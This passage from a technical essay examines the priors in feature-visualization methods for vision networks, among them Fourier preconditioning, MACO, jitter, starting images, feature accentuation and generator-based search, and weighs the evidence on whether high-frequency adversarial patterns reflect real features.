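For a linear unit with weights $w$, gradient ascent from a blank image in whitened coordinates gives $t\eta C w$ after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. This is exactly the optimum $Cw/\lambda$ under a Gaussian penalty with weight $\lambda = 1/(t\eta)$, so stopping early gives the same image as adding the penalty to the objective. Because a linear unit's activation has no finite maximum, there is no unpenalized optimum at which the two methods would differ.

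To see what happens when there is an optimum, suppose the activation is $w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}|x|^2$, which peaks at $x = w$. Take the coarse and fine patterns from before, with weights 1 and 3, natural variances 1 and 1/64, and a step size of 0.1. The numbers are again invented for illustration.

| Steps in whitened coordinates | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern | Fine pattern's share of the energy |
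|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.37 | 85% |
| 2,560 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 90% |
| Optimum | 1.00 | 3.00 | 90% |

In pixel coordinates, the fine pattern would have 90 percent of the energy from the first step on. In whitened coordinates, it approaches its final strength about 64 times more slowly than the coarse pattern, so the same objective produces a smooth image after 20 steps of ascent and a textured one after 1,000.

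In practice, gradient ascent seems to stop before it reaches an optimum. In *Feature Visualization*, the preconditioner reduced high-frequency patterns even with all other regularizers turned off, which would not have happened if the searches with and without it had reached the same optimum. The slow improvement of the images with more steps is also consistent with this. Where a network has many local optima, the preconditioner affects which one the search reaches, so even a fully converged search can depend on it.

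Preconditioning should therefore be counted as a prior. Pixel coordinates impose a prior too, since they correspond to $C$ being the identity matrix, which favors static. A prior that comes from the coordinates is weaker than a penalty, because enough steps in a consistent direction can overcome it. To check how much it contributes, one can run the ascent ten times longer and see whether the content changes.

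In 2023 Fel and colleagues found that Fourier preconditioning no longer suppressed fine detail in some newer networks. They generated ten images for each of the 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and averaged the images' Fourier magnitudes. The images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Images from the older networks LeNet and VGG had not shown this excess. Fel and colleagues suspect that in very deep networks the scaling toward low frequencies stops working and fine patterns eventually appear in the images.

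### MACO and its fixed spectrum

In response they proposed magnitude-constrained optimization, or MACO, in which fine detail cannot grow however long the ascent runs. Fel and colleagues give the following procedure:

1. Compute the Fourier magnitudes of many photographs, such as those in ImageNet, and average them. This gives one fixed magnitude $r_f$ for each wave, which serves for every unit.
2. Draw a random phase $\varphi_f$ for each wave.
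3. Combine the fixed magnitudes with the current phases and apply the inverse Fourier transform to get an image.
4. Crop the image at random, add a little noise and run the result through the network.
5. Compute how the activation would change with each phase, and move the phases a step in the direction that raises it.
6. Repeat from step 3. In their experiments they ran 256 steps.

The final image is

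$$x^{*} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi^{*}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $\varphi^{*}$ stands for the final phases. The search adjusts half as many numbers as a search over the full spectrum, and there is no penalty weight to tune.

Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes with experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. This is a good reason to expect images that people can read, but a network may respond to differences in magnitude that people hardly notice.

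The linear unit makes clear what the constraint does. Let $\theta_f$ be the phase of the unit's weight $W_f$. Apart from a constant factor, its activation on a MACO image is

$$s = \sum_f r_f\, |W_f| \cos(\varphi_f - \theta_f)$$

Each term is largest when $\varphi_f = \theta_f$, so the ascent matches the phases of the unit's weights regardless of their sizes. In the example with two patterns, the fine pattern appears at an eighth of the coarse one's strength whether its weight is 3, 30 or 0.03. In a penalized search, it would have been stronger for a more sensitive unit. If the weight is zero, the wave still appears at full strength and keeps its initial phase, so part of the picture comes from the random initialization.

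Every MACO image therefore has the same overall contrast, whatever the unit, because the total energy is fixed. The average correlation between pixels at any given distance and direction is also the same, because it depends only on the magnitudes. (Clipping pixel values for display can change both slightly.) As a result, MACO cannot produce a uniformly blue image for a unit that responds to clear sky, or fill the image with a fine regular grid for a unit that responds to window screens. A photograph of a window screen has sharp peaks in its spectrum at the frequencies of the mesh, but averaging over thousands of unrelated photographs removes them.

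Fel and colleagues present MACO as a way to avoid explicit regularization and learned image models. It avoids both, but it still imposes a strong prior, because its constraint comes from a collection of photographs and is the same for every unit. They acknowledge a related limitation: a visualization may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal spurious features that a network has learned.

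A natural spectrum is also far from enough to make an image natural. Every MACO run starts from an image that has exactly the prescribed magnitudes but looks something like clouds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) nevertheless describes MACO as keeping the image within the natural image distribution.

They use MACO to visualize the neurons that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, then look for text descriptions that match the image. They also test whether the generated images preserve what drove the original prediction. For a vision transformer, top-1 accuracy in this test was 0.11 when they visualized neurons and 0.99 when they visualized sparse autoencoder features. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, it was 0.92 with neurons and 0.80 with sparse autoencoder features. MACO fixes the spectrum in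 all these cases, so a natural spectrum does not guarantee that an image preserves what drove the prediction.

The constraint may also leave adversarial patterns in place. Fel and colleagues report that, with both random transformations turned off, MACO reached an average class score of 11.7 on one transformer, against 12.4 for the unconstrained Fourier method. A very high activation therefore did not require the excess high-frequency energy. But photographs contain some fine detail, and a perturbation too faint to see can change a network's output. MACO limits the strength of the high-frequency waves and leaves the search free to arrange them, so an image can look smooth even when much of its activation comes from texture that nobody notices.

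### Where high-frequency patterns come from

Part of the explanation is how networks shrink the image as they process it. A max pooling layer divides its input into small blocks and passes on only the largest value in each. During backpropagation, only the position of that value receives a gradient, and the others in the block get zero. With two-by-two blocks, the gradient is zero at three out of four positions, which leaves isolated spikes.

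Strided convolutions, which move a filter more than one pixel at a time, cause a more regular pattern. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels in a row once and others twice. In two dimensions, it covers pixels one, two or four times, which leaves a checkerboard in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* suggested this cause, drawing on work on such checkerboards by Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016).

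In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation by measuring how much of the gradient's power lies at high frequencies in successive layers of ResNet50. The share jumped at each max-pooling layer, even in an untrained network, so the jumps cannot reflect anything learned from photographs. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over each block, the high frequencies diminished.

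To test how much the fine part of the gradient matters, they then compared how well the gradient predicts the effect of small input changes with and without its high frequencies. The filtered gradient was nearly as accurate as the full one, and much better than a gradient of zeros or one with its entries shuffled, so the fine part contributed little for the input changes they tried. Gradient ascent produces changes made up of the fine patterns themselves, and these would be a harder test.

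Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offered a different explanation in 2015. The first layer of their network contained edge detectors of different frequencies. On photographs, the five lowest-frequency detectors had an average activation of 90, while the five highest-frequency detectors averaged 5.4. To use both, the next layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency detectors. The gradient passes back through the same weights, which would give it too much high-frequency detail.

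The two explanations are compatible but have opposite implications for a frequency prior. Spikes from pooling in an untrained network are unrelated to photographs, so a prior that removes them does little harm. Large weights that compensate for weak signals exist because the fine detail is useful, so a prior that removes that detail does more harm.

In the two-pattern example, full compensation would mean a weight of 8 on the fine pattern, since its standard deviation is an eighth of the coarse one's. Each pattern would then account for half of the variation in the unit's activation on photographs. The fine pattern would have 98 percent of the energy in an image of the weights and 1.5 percent in the image under the $1/f^2$ prior, so a viewer of either image would not conclude that the two patterns matter equally.

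### Whether the removed patterns belong to the unit

Even a checkerboard caused by pooling is faithful to the unit in one sense, because pooling is part of the function that computes the unit's activation, and the pattern raises that activation. The dispute is over whether such patterns also affect the unit's activation on photographs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations work by altering useful features that people can't see. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation an adversary could add. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, so the network can learn to rely on features that these perturbations alter.

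To test this, they took images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and perturbed each one slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, chosen at random. They then relabeled each image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "ship". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabeled images and tested it on unperturbed, correctly labeled photographs. It was right on 63.3 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

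In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on anything visible in the images would learn the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent. On a reduced ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 percent in the first version and 64.4 percent in the stricter one. The perturbations must have contained information that is also present in ordinary photographs and predicts their labels.

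Citing *Feature Visualization* among others, Ilyas and colleagues concluded from this that priors that make explanations such as feature visualizations readable hide features that the network uses. They argued that an explanation of an ordinarily trained network therefore can't be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that getting both requires changing how the network is trained.

This goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment concerns small perturbations of any frequency, whereas a frequency prior removes fine-scale patterns. The two categories overlap but may not be the same. The experiment also concerns class outputs and provides little evidence about individual units inside the network. Ilyas and colleagues note that other adversarial examples may have a different cause, since Nakkiran had constructed perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful.

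In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) examined how common the two kinds of adversarial perturbation are. They repeated the relabeling experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent on CIFAR-10. They then trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation alters a real feature of the data, the copies should react too. If only the original network reacts, the perturbation exploits a quirk of its particular weights, which they call an adversarial bug.

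The copies hardly reacted to 64.3 percent of the successful perturbations when no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range. This share fell to 14.5 percent at a limit of 5/255 and to 0.2 percent at 8/255. Training on perturbations designed not to affect the copies gave accuracies of 11.3 and 7.8 percent on ordinary photographs, no better than guessing.

Ordinary perturbations and deliberately network-specific ones also differ in how well they survive random flips, crops, rotations and color changes. Ordinary perturbations kept their effect 95 percent of the time, while about 86 percent of the images with network-specific perturbations went back to their original label. The networks had been trained with the same random changes, which probably made the difference larger.

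Feature visualization changes pixels by far more than 8/255. If the trend extends that far, much of the texture in an unregularized image reflects features that other networks would also have learned from the same photographs. This is a long extrapolation, because Crawford and colleagues started from small photographs and attacked class outputs, while a visualization usually starts from noise and often targets a unit in the middle of the network. The same method could show whether the trend extends to visualizations of class outputs, by testing unregularized ones on independently trained copies of the network.

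The evidence does not support treating high-frequency patterns as mere noise. Some of their power comes from the architecture and would be there without training. But perturbations that look equally meaningless carry information that networks use on ordinary photographs. A frequency prior can't separate these components because it acts only on scale.

### Adversarially trained networks

Changing the network can also produce readable images. Adversarial training searches for the small perturbation of each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the perturbed image. This penalizes reliance on features that a small perturbation can reverse.

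*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) reports that adversarially trained networks give recognizable visualizations with little or no regularization. Fel and colleagues also note that high-frequency patterns are rarer with these networks. This is hard to explain if pooling and strides are the only cause of high-frequency patterns, because adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its architecture.

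Changing the training procedure itself also matters. Ilyas and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust features and found that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network classified 42.2 percent of images correctly under perturbations of up to 3/255 but only 2.0 percent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network reached 61.6 percent. The network had gone back to using non-robust features, which were still present in the modified images.

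A simple model from Ilyas and colleagues connects adversarial training with the priors discussed above. Two classes have Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. Without adversarial training, the best classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it relies heavily on components that vary little, even if they differ only slightly between the classes. Adversarial training blends $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix. As the allowed perturbation grows, the weights become less extreme and tend to line up better with $\mu$, the visible difference between the classes.

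Ordinary training would produce the weights 1 and 3 in the two-pattern example if $\mu$ were 1 for the coarse pattern and 0.047 for the fine one. The fine pattern alone would identify the class correctly 65 percent of the time, and adding it to the coarse pattern would raise accuracy from 84.1 to 85.7 percent. An adversary could reverse the fine pattern's average contribution with a change of only 0.094.

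A prior with covariance $\Sigma$ turns the ordinary classifier's weights into $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \mu$. The regularized image of the ordinary classifier and the plain image of a strongly robust one can therefore look alike, because both show the difference between the class averages. This difference is close to what the robust classifier responds to, but the ordinary classifier is three times as sensitive to a fine pattern that is almost invisible in its regularized image.

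Adversarial training in effect moves the prior from the visualization into the network, and Ilyas and colleagues describe it as a prior on what the network learns. It also produces a different and often less accurate network. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.1 to 87.8 percent. A readable image from the robust network is good evidence about that network, but it doesn't show what the ordinary network does with fine texture.

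## Random transformations and starting images

Two other common priors are moving the image at random before each ascent step and choosing the starting image. Neither adds a penalty term or changes the network.

### Maximizing an average activation

Random shifts, known as jitter, came into use in 2015 with Google's "inceptionism" images. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), credit jitter with sharper and more vivid results. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues used a longer sequence of transformations, which later work often copies. At each step, they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

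With $\tau$ for a random transformation, the ascent then climbs the average activation

$$\bar{s}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[s(\tau(x))\big]$$

Each step uses the gradient for one random transformation, which is a noisy estimate of the gradient of $\bar{s}$, but most of the noise cancels over many small steps. The difference $s(x) - \bar{s}(x)$, the activation lost to the transformations, acts like a penalty. Unlike total variation, this penalty depends on the unit: if a unit responds equally to an image in every position, shifting the image adds no penalty. Researchers set the prior by choosing the transformations, usually without regard to the unit.

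For a linear unit, shifting the image one way has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so $\bar{s}$ is the activation of a unit with averaged weights. Suppose the weights are $(+1, -1, +1, -1)$ on a row of four pixels that wraps around at its ends. A shift by one pixel turns them into $(-1, +1, -1, +1)$, and the average over shifts of 0 and 1 is zero everywhere. Matching stripes give the original unit an activation of 4 before the shift and −4 after it, so adding them to the image does not increase $\bar{s}$. Averaging only partly cancels the weights for wider stripes. The weights $(+1, +1, -1, -1)$ average to $(0, +1, 0, -1)$, which has half the energy.

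Averaging over these two shifts multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency $f$ by $\cos(\pi f)$. The factor is 0 at 0.5 cycles per pixel, 0.71 at 0.25 and 0.99 at 0.05. For a linear unit, jitter is therefore another way to blur the gradient, and larger shifts blur it more. Averaging over 16 equally likely shifts of 0 to 15 pixels reduces a wave 32 pixels long to 64 percent of its amplitude and removes a wave 16 pixels long.

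Large shifts should therefore make it harder to optimize an image for a single neuron at a fixed position, especially one that responds to fine patterns. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, optimized images for the neuron at the center of each channel and found that high jitter did not reliably produce a high activation. Longon removed jitter in two early blocks and reduced it to 4 pixels in some of the layers that follow, accepting that the images would be less interpretable.

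### Channels and the stride grid

Most images in *Feature Visualization* target a whole channel, and random shifts do much less to suppress fine stripes in that case. Suppose a channel subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbor from it and replaces negative results with zero. On stripes that alternate between +1 and −1, its outputs are 2, 0, 2, 0. If the stripes move by one pixel, the outputs become 0, 2, 0, 2, and the sum is the same. Averaging over shifts therefore doesn't change the sum, so the finest possible stripes raise the objective as much as they would without shifts.

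With a stride of two, the channel computes only every second output, so the stripes give 2, 2 in one alignment and 0, 0 in the other. Averaged over both alignments, the channel's sum is half of what it would be if the same detector ran at every pixel. The same holds for any stride, with a different factor. Random shifts therefore remove only the advantage that the ascent gains from a particular alignment with the grid. They suppress gradient checkerboards because those patterns depend on that alignment.

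*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) calculates that the strides in the classifier InceptionResnetV2 multiply to 60, which puts the points of its sampling grid 60 pixels apart, so exact invariance should hold for only one in 3,600 shifts. The two rounds of jitter in *Feature Visualization* together span about 24 pixels in each direction, less than half that spacing, so patterns tied to the grid could survive. The 2018 paper also proves that a channel's average does not depend on the image's alignment with the grid if the channel's values between grid points can be reconstructed from its values on the grid, so shifts do not affect the objective for such a channel.

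Jitter alone does little to prevent fine texture in channel images. Olah and colleagues found even small transformations very effective, but especially when combined with a prior on frequencies. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found that total variation regularization alone gave images as good as those made with both total variation and jitter. They wrote that jitter made images crisp but did not fix unnatural colors or repeated fragments of objects.

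### What rotation and scaling can hide

Rotating an image by 5 degrees moves a point that is 10 pixels from the center by 0.9 pixels, and a point that is 100 pixels from the center by 8.7 pixels. Scaling the image by 5 percent moves the same points by 0.5 and 5 pixels. For a linear unit, random rotation and scaling therefore both blur the picture more near its edges than in the middle.

Random transformations can also hide how selective a unit is. Suppose a unit responds only to lines within 2 degrees of horizontal. Random rotations of up to 5 degrees will often move a single horizontal line out of that range, so a fan of lines at slightly different angles may activate the unit more on average. Someone looking at the fan would underestimate the unit's precision.

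Scaling poses a similar risk in ResNet18, where each block adds its input to its own computed result. Longon found channels in which the input responded to a small version of a feature, the computed result to a larger version, and the sum to both. In two blocks, about 18 percent of channels met the criteria for this pattern, which relied on enlarging a visualization twofold. Random scaling by 5 percent leaves the size difference visible, but scaling by up to a factor of two would average over it, and the images for the input and the computed result might then look alike. Longon applied the criteria only to synthetic images, but also tested the channels' role on ImageNet photographs by fixing the channels at their average activation. Compared with fixing randomly chosen channels, this hurt the network's accuracy more on enlarged photographs than on ordinary ones, though the effect was small.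 It is still unknown how the channels themselves respond to photographs at different scales.

A viewer cannot conclude that a unit tolerates rotation just because its visualization still activates it when rotated, since the method selected the image for that property. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* that a unit's most exciting images cannot show which changes leave its response constant. They search for such changes directly by altering a reference image's representation in an earlier layer as much as possible while holding the unit's activation steady.

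The average $\bar{s}$ contains no information about photographs. It is high for any pattern that keeps activating the unit under the chosen transformations, and such a pattern can be adversarial. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) maximizes the same kind of average, with a limit on the distance from an original image, to make images that a network still misclassifies after they are transformed. Recent papers sometimes claim more for random transformations than this average supports. *Probing the Probes* uses a software library's default rotation, scaling and cropping and describes them as regularizing toward natural image statistics. *SALVE* expects its own sequence of transformations to encourage semantically meaningful patterns.

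### How the starting image selects an optimum

The starting image is also a prior, because it can determine which of a unit's activation peaks the viewer sees. For example, the activation $s(x) = -(x^2 - 1)^2$, which depends on a single number $x$, has equally high peaks at −1 and 1. Ascent in small steps from between the peaks ends at 1 if $x$ starts positive and at −1 if it starts negative.

The start can also persist in the final image without any choice between peaks. For a linear unit and no penalty, ascent from $x_0$ gives

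$$x_t = x_0 + t\eta w$$

after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. If $x_0$ is a photograph of a mower on a lawn and the unit ignores grass, the lawn stays exactly as it was. L2 decay would gradually remove it.

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues made use of this dependence. They wanted to show the different kinds of image, or facets, to which one unit responds, such as the produce shelves and the storefront for a "grocery store" output. Their method for a class output has six steps:

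1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers.
3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map so that similar ones lie close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster.
6. Run regularized ascent from each of the ten blurry averages instead of from noise.

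The results had more natural colors and more coherent scenes than earlier images. For the bell pepper unit, one starting image produced a red pepper on a white background and another produced green peppers on the plant. However, the researchers set the number of clusters by hand, so the number of facets is not evidence of how many the unit has.

Nguyen and colleagues also blended two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started the ascent from each blend, to see how the starting image guides the result. The ascent usually produced one facet or the other, seldom a mixture. The results kept the color scheme and setting of the starting image, but details such as the number of ostriches changed. In one series, however, starting images of stuffed or cut-open peppers led to whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network might never have learned to associate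 stuffing with the class, or that whole peppers, being more common, might be reachable from a wider range of starting images.

They concluded from the improved images that classifiers learn the context and global structure of objects, much as generative models do. Their milk can example shows a problem with this conclusion. Ascent without a mean image produced a can with no relevant setting. The mean image for the class contained a blurry brown surface, and ascent from it produced a can on a table. Ascent added detail to the brown area, but the starting image already contained something table-like there. Finding out whether the unit responds to tables would require the same test as for the grass around the mower.

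Other cases in the same paper are better evidence, because the starting image lacked what the final image shows. Ascent for the ostrich unit produced ostriches even from an average of images of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. For the "fishing reel" unit, ascent from a photograph of a fish added more fish and no reels, which suggests that fish activate the unit. For some neurons in the two layers before the output, ascent produced nearly the same picture from any starting image. For one of them, average images of photocopiers and of trucks both turned into something like a yellow dog. Neither total variation nor jitter favors dogs or ostriches, so this content must come from the network.

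In 2017, Olah and colleagues judged that starting optimization from diverse photographs had brought limited success. Researchers returned to the idea in 2024, this time to explain why a unit responds to one particular photograph.

### Feature accentuation

Hamblin and colleagues introduced this method in *Feature Accentuation* (2024). It starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever activates the unit, while a penalty keeps the result close to the photograph. The objective is

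$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\, s(\tau(x)) - \lambda \,\big\| f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \big\| \,\Big]$$

where $f_\ell$ stands for the activations of an early layer of the same network. Each step averages over 16 random crops with added noise, and each crop applies to both images, so the comparison is always between matching regions.

The layer in which the penalty measures distance visibly affects the image. A penalty on pixel distance allows faint patterns across the whole background, because a faint stripe changes each pixel only slightly. Early layers contain edge detectors that respond strongly to such stripes, so a penalty there confines the changes to relevant parts of the picture. A penalty in late layers allows too much change, and distortions appear.

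This penalty makes the photograph part of the objective as well as the starting point. If the penalty is interpreted as a prior over images, $x_0$ is the most probable image, so each photograph defines a different prior. Most of the visible content comes from the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues write that their explanations come exclusively from the network under study, since the method uses no generator or adversarially trained network, but this is true only of the models involved.

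*Feature Accentuation* describes two cases in which it is misleading to attribute to the unit only the difference between the final image and the photograph. If the photograph already shows the feature as strongly as possible, the ascent changes nothing, although the unit responds to much of the picture. If the photograph has nothing to do with the unit, the ascent changes a great deal. For example, Hamblin and colleagues accentuated an image of an iguana toward "school bus", one of the outputs that the image inhibited most. A viewer might wrongly infer from the result that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana.

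Their remedy is to combine the image with a heatmap of the regions that affect the unit's activation on the original photograph, and hide changes elsewhere. They scale the heatmap against those of many other photographs, so it can be blank for an irrelevant image. This shows whether the unit was responding to a region, but the user still sets the thresholds at which a region appears.

Accentuated images also activate the network's layers in a pattern typical of their class. Their activation patterns correlated more closely with those of other photographs of the class than the photographs' patterns did with each other. Removing the distance penalty while keeping the same starting photographs made the patterns more like those of ordinary visualizations. Starting from a photograph is therefore not enough to keep the internal processing natural, and the penalty accounts for part of the result.

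In another check, Hamblin and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, a few layers at a time. As they randomized more layers, the accentuations first changed a photograph of a junco, a small bird, toward seemingly arbitrary targets, and then left it almost intact. The accentuations thus depend on what the network has learned. The final photograph also shows that an image can look natural when the unit contributes nothing to it.

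Keeping the objective fixed and changing only the starting image is a more direct way to measure that image's effect on the result. The method in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) allows this comparison because it runs the same optimization from either noise or a photograph. Content that appears in both results does not depend on starting from the photograph.

### A steered start in Stable Diffusion

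The starting image had an even larger effect in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026), in which Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualized units in one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared raw channels with sparse autoencoder features. The ascent adjusted the compressed image representation that the model works in, and a decoder turned the result into a picture.

Each starting image came from steering, which means adding a multiple of the unit's direction to the layer's activations while the model generates an image. The ascent then ran for 100 steps from that image. When it started from random noise instead, the image for every channel and feature tested collapsed into high-frequency noise, even though the other regularizers were still available.

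This comparison covered six raw channels and six sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers had selected because their steered images looked promising. The only alternative starting image was random noise, so the experiment can't distinguish the benefit of a natural-looking start from the benefit of one related to the unit. An ordinary generated image, or one steered toward a different unit, might have worked just as well.

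Steering also shows what a unit makes the model generate, which may differ from what activates the unit, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski stress. In their clearest example, feature 9984, the steered images had no consistent diagonal structure, but the ascent produced diagonal strokes from several random seeds and at several stages of denoising, so the diagonals did not come from the starting images. For feature 10331, the ascent produced human figures at two stages, but at a third it produced plain images that resembled the steered starting images and had an activation of only 1.8.

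Raw channels and sparse autoencoder features also needed different settings:

| Setting | Raw channels | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength | 50 | 500 |
| Total variation weight | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient blur | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty on the mean and spread of the compressed values | 0 | 0.5 |

Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute any difference in interpretability between the two groups to the sparse autoencoder. But each group has its own prior, tuned to give the best-looking images, so part of the difference may come from the priors. The comparison does support the claim that readable images are easier to get for sparse autoencoder features in this layer.

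A high activation can't distinguish the adversarial images from the informative ones either. Two raw channels reached 14.3 and 11.7, against normal ranges of 3–5 and 2.5–3.5, and their images were hard to interpret. The paper takes this as a sign that the ascent had found adversarial maxima. But feature 9984, whose image had readable diagonals, reached 10.6 against a normal maximum of 3–4. Each of the three activations was about three times the top of its normal range.

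### Choosing settings by appearance

Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned one group of settings at a time and kept a change only if the images looked better, since they had no accepted measure of interpretability to use instead. They limited the ascent to 100 steps because 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the same step size brought back high-frequency patterns. The 100-step limit also restricts how far the image can move from its starting point.

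This kind of selection is itself a prior, because it favors readable images whatever the unit. Suppose, for illustration, that each setting has a 10 percent chance of producing a recognizable image for reasons unrelated to the unit. The best of four independent attempts would then be recognizable 34 percent of the time, and the best of twenty 88 percent of the time. Real settings are not independent, and chance matters less when one setting has to work for many units than when a setting is chosen separately for each unit.

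During tuning, one raw channel seemed to show a house-like structure, but Szokalski and Modrzejewski then noticed the same structure on unrelated channels with the same random seed. They could recognize it as an artifact only because they had compared channels.

Feature 14 is harder to judge. Its image looked like a muddy crowd with weak transformations and became clear cables with strong ones, including rotations of up to 45 degrees. The two penalties on the compressed values could produce the same change. Szokalski and Modrzejewski think the stronger priors helped the ascent escape an uninterpretable local maximum. Cables also appear among the feature's natural exemplars, which independently supports the cable image but does not show that the crowd-like texture is irrelevant to the unit. A researcher who chooses by appearance would discard that texture whether or not it is relevant.

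Overfitting of the settings is less of a worry for the main examples, features 9984 and 10331, because neither was among the six features used in most of the tuning. But some choices were still left open for each feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski could not decide whether to add noise matched to the stage of denoising, so they ran both versions and reported the better-looking one.

Hamblin and colleagues narrowed one such choice, the value of $\lambda$, without looking at the images. They measured the distance between the accentuated image and the photograph, in the layer where the penalty is applied, at very small and very large values of $\lambda$. Useful values of $\lambda$ give distances between these two extremes. The useful range differed between networks but varied little across photographs and units, so one search per layer is enough. Someone still has to decide how much exaggeration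 to show within that range.

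## Generator networks as the search space

A starting photograph influences the final image, but the ascent can still change every pixel independently. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues prevented this with deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), in which a generator produces the image from a code and the ascent can change only the code.

### How the generator learns to draw

The generator came from research on reconstructing photographs. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) ran photographs through the classifier AlexNet, recorded the activations of one layer, and trained a generator to redraw each photograph from those activations alone. DGN-AM uses a generator for layer fc6 of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. This layer summarizes the whole image in 4,096 numbers, which serve as the code.

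Training pushes the generator toward three goals:

- The picture should match the original photograph pixel by pixel.
- When the picture runs through the classifier, an earlier layer should have much the same activations as it had for the original.
- A second network, which learns at the same time to tell generated pictures from photographs, should fail to do so.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tried leaving out some of these goals. With the pixel comparison alone, the pictures were blurry, because the safest guess is an average of all the photographs that fit the code. Adding only the second network made the pictures sharp, but the objects in them were not those in the original photographs, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blur satisfies both goals.

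A code therefore determines only part of the picture, and the generator fills in the rest using what it has learned about photographs. Even with all three goals, the pixel distance between a photograph and its redrawing from fc6 was 55 percent of the average distance between two different test photographs. Pixel distance can be large even when two images look alike, as when a striped pattern shifts by one stripe. The redrawings did keep the colors and positions of large objects. The code seems to fix mostly the layout, while the generator supplies much of the finer detail.

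### Ascent over codes

With $\Phi$ for the unit's activation, $G$ for the generator and $y$ for the code, DGN-AM looks for

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \big( \Phi(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \big)$$

where $\lambda = 0.005$. The weights of both networks stay fixed during the search:

1. Start from a random code.
2. Draw an image from the code with the generator.
3. Compute the gradient for every pixel as in the plain procedure, then pass it back through the generator to get a gradient for each of the 4,096 numbers.
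4. Move the code a small step uphill, with a slight pull toward zero from the penalty.
5. Clip each number to between 0 and three standard deviations, measured on the codes of real photographs.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Most of the prior comes from limiting the search to images the generator can produce, and the penalty on the code contributes only a small part. A strong enough activation can outweigh an ordinary penalty on an image, but the search cannot return an image outside the generator's range, however strongly the unit would respond to it.

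A linear generator shows the difference. Suppose it draws the image $x = Bh$ from a code $h$, and a linear unit has weights $w$. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h \rVert^2$, the optimal image is

$$x^{*} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, B B^{\top} w$$

This is the earlier formula for a Gaussian prior with $C = BB^{\top}$. But if the code has fewer numbers than the image, the prior has zero variance in some directions, and lowering $\lambda$ still doesn't let the image vary in those directions.

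In the mower and grass example, a unit that mowers excite and grass inhibits equally has weights $w = (1, -1)$. Under the Gaussian prior with a correlation of 0.8 and $\lambda = 1$, the optimal image is $(0.2, -0.2)$, which has less grass than average. If a generator has a single code number and always sets the grass value to 0.8 times the mower value, the optimal image becomes $(0.2, 0.16)$, which has more grass than average even though grass lowers the unit's activation. With weights of $(0.8, -1)$, the gradient for the code would be zero and the search would never move, even though a mower on bare ground would activate the unit.

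A real generator is nonlinear and far more flexible than a linear one. But a color image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values, and small changes to a code of 4,096 numbers can alter the image in at most 4,096 independent ways. The generator probably can't produce most high-frequency patterns.

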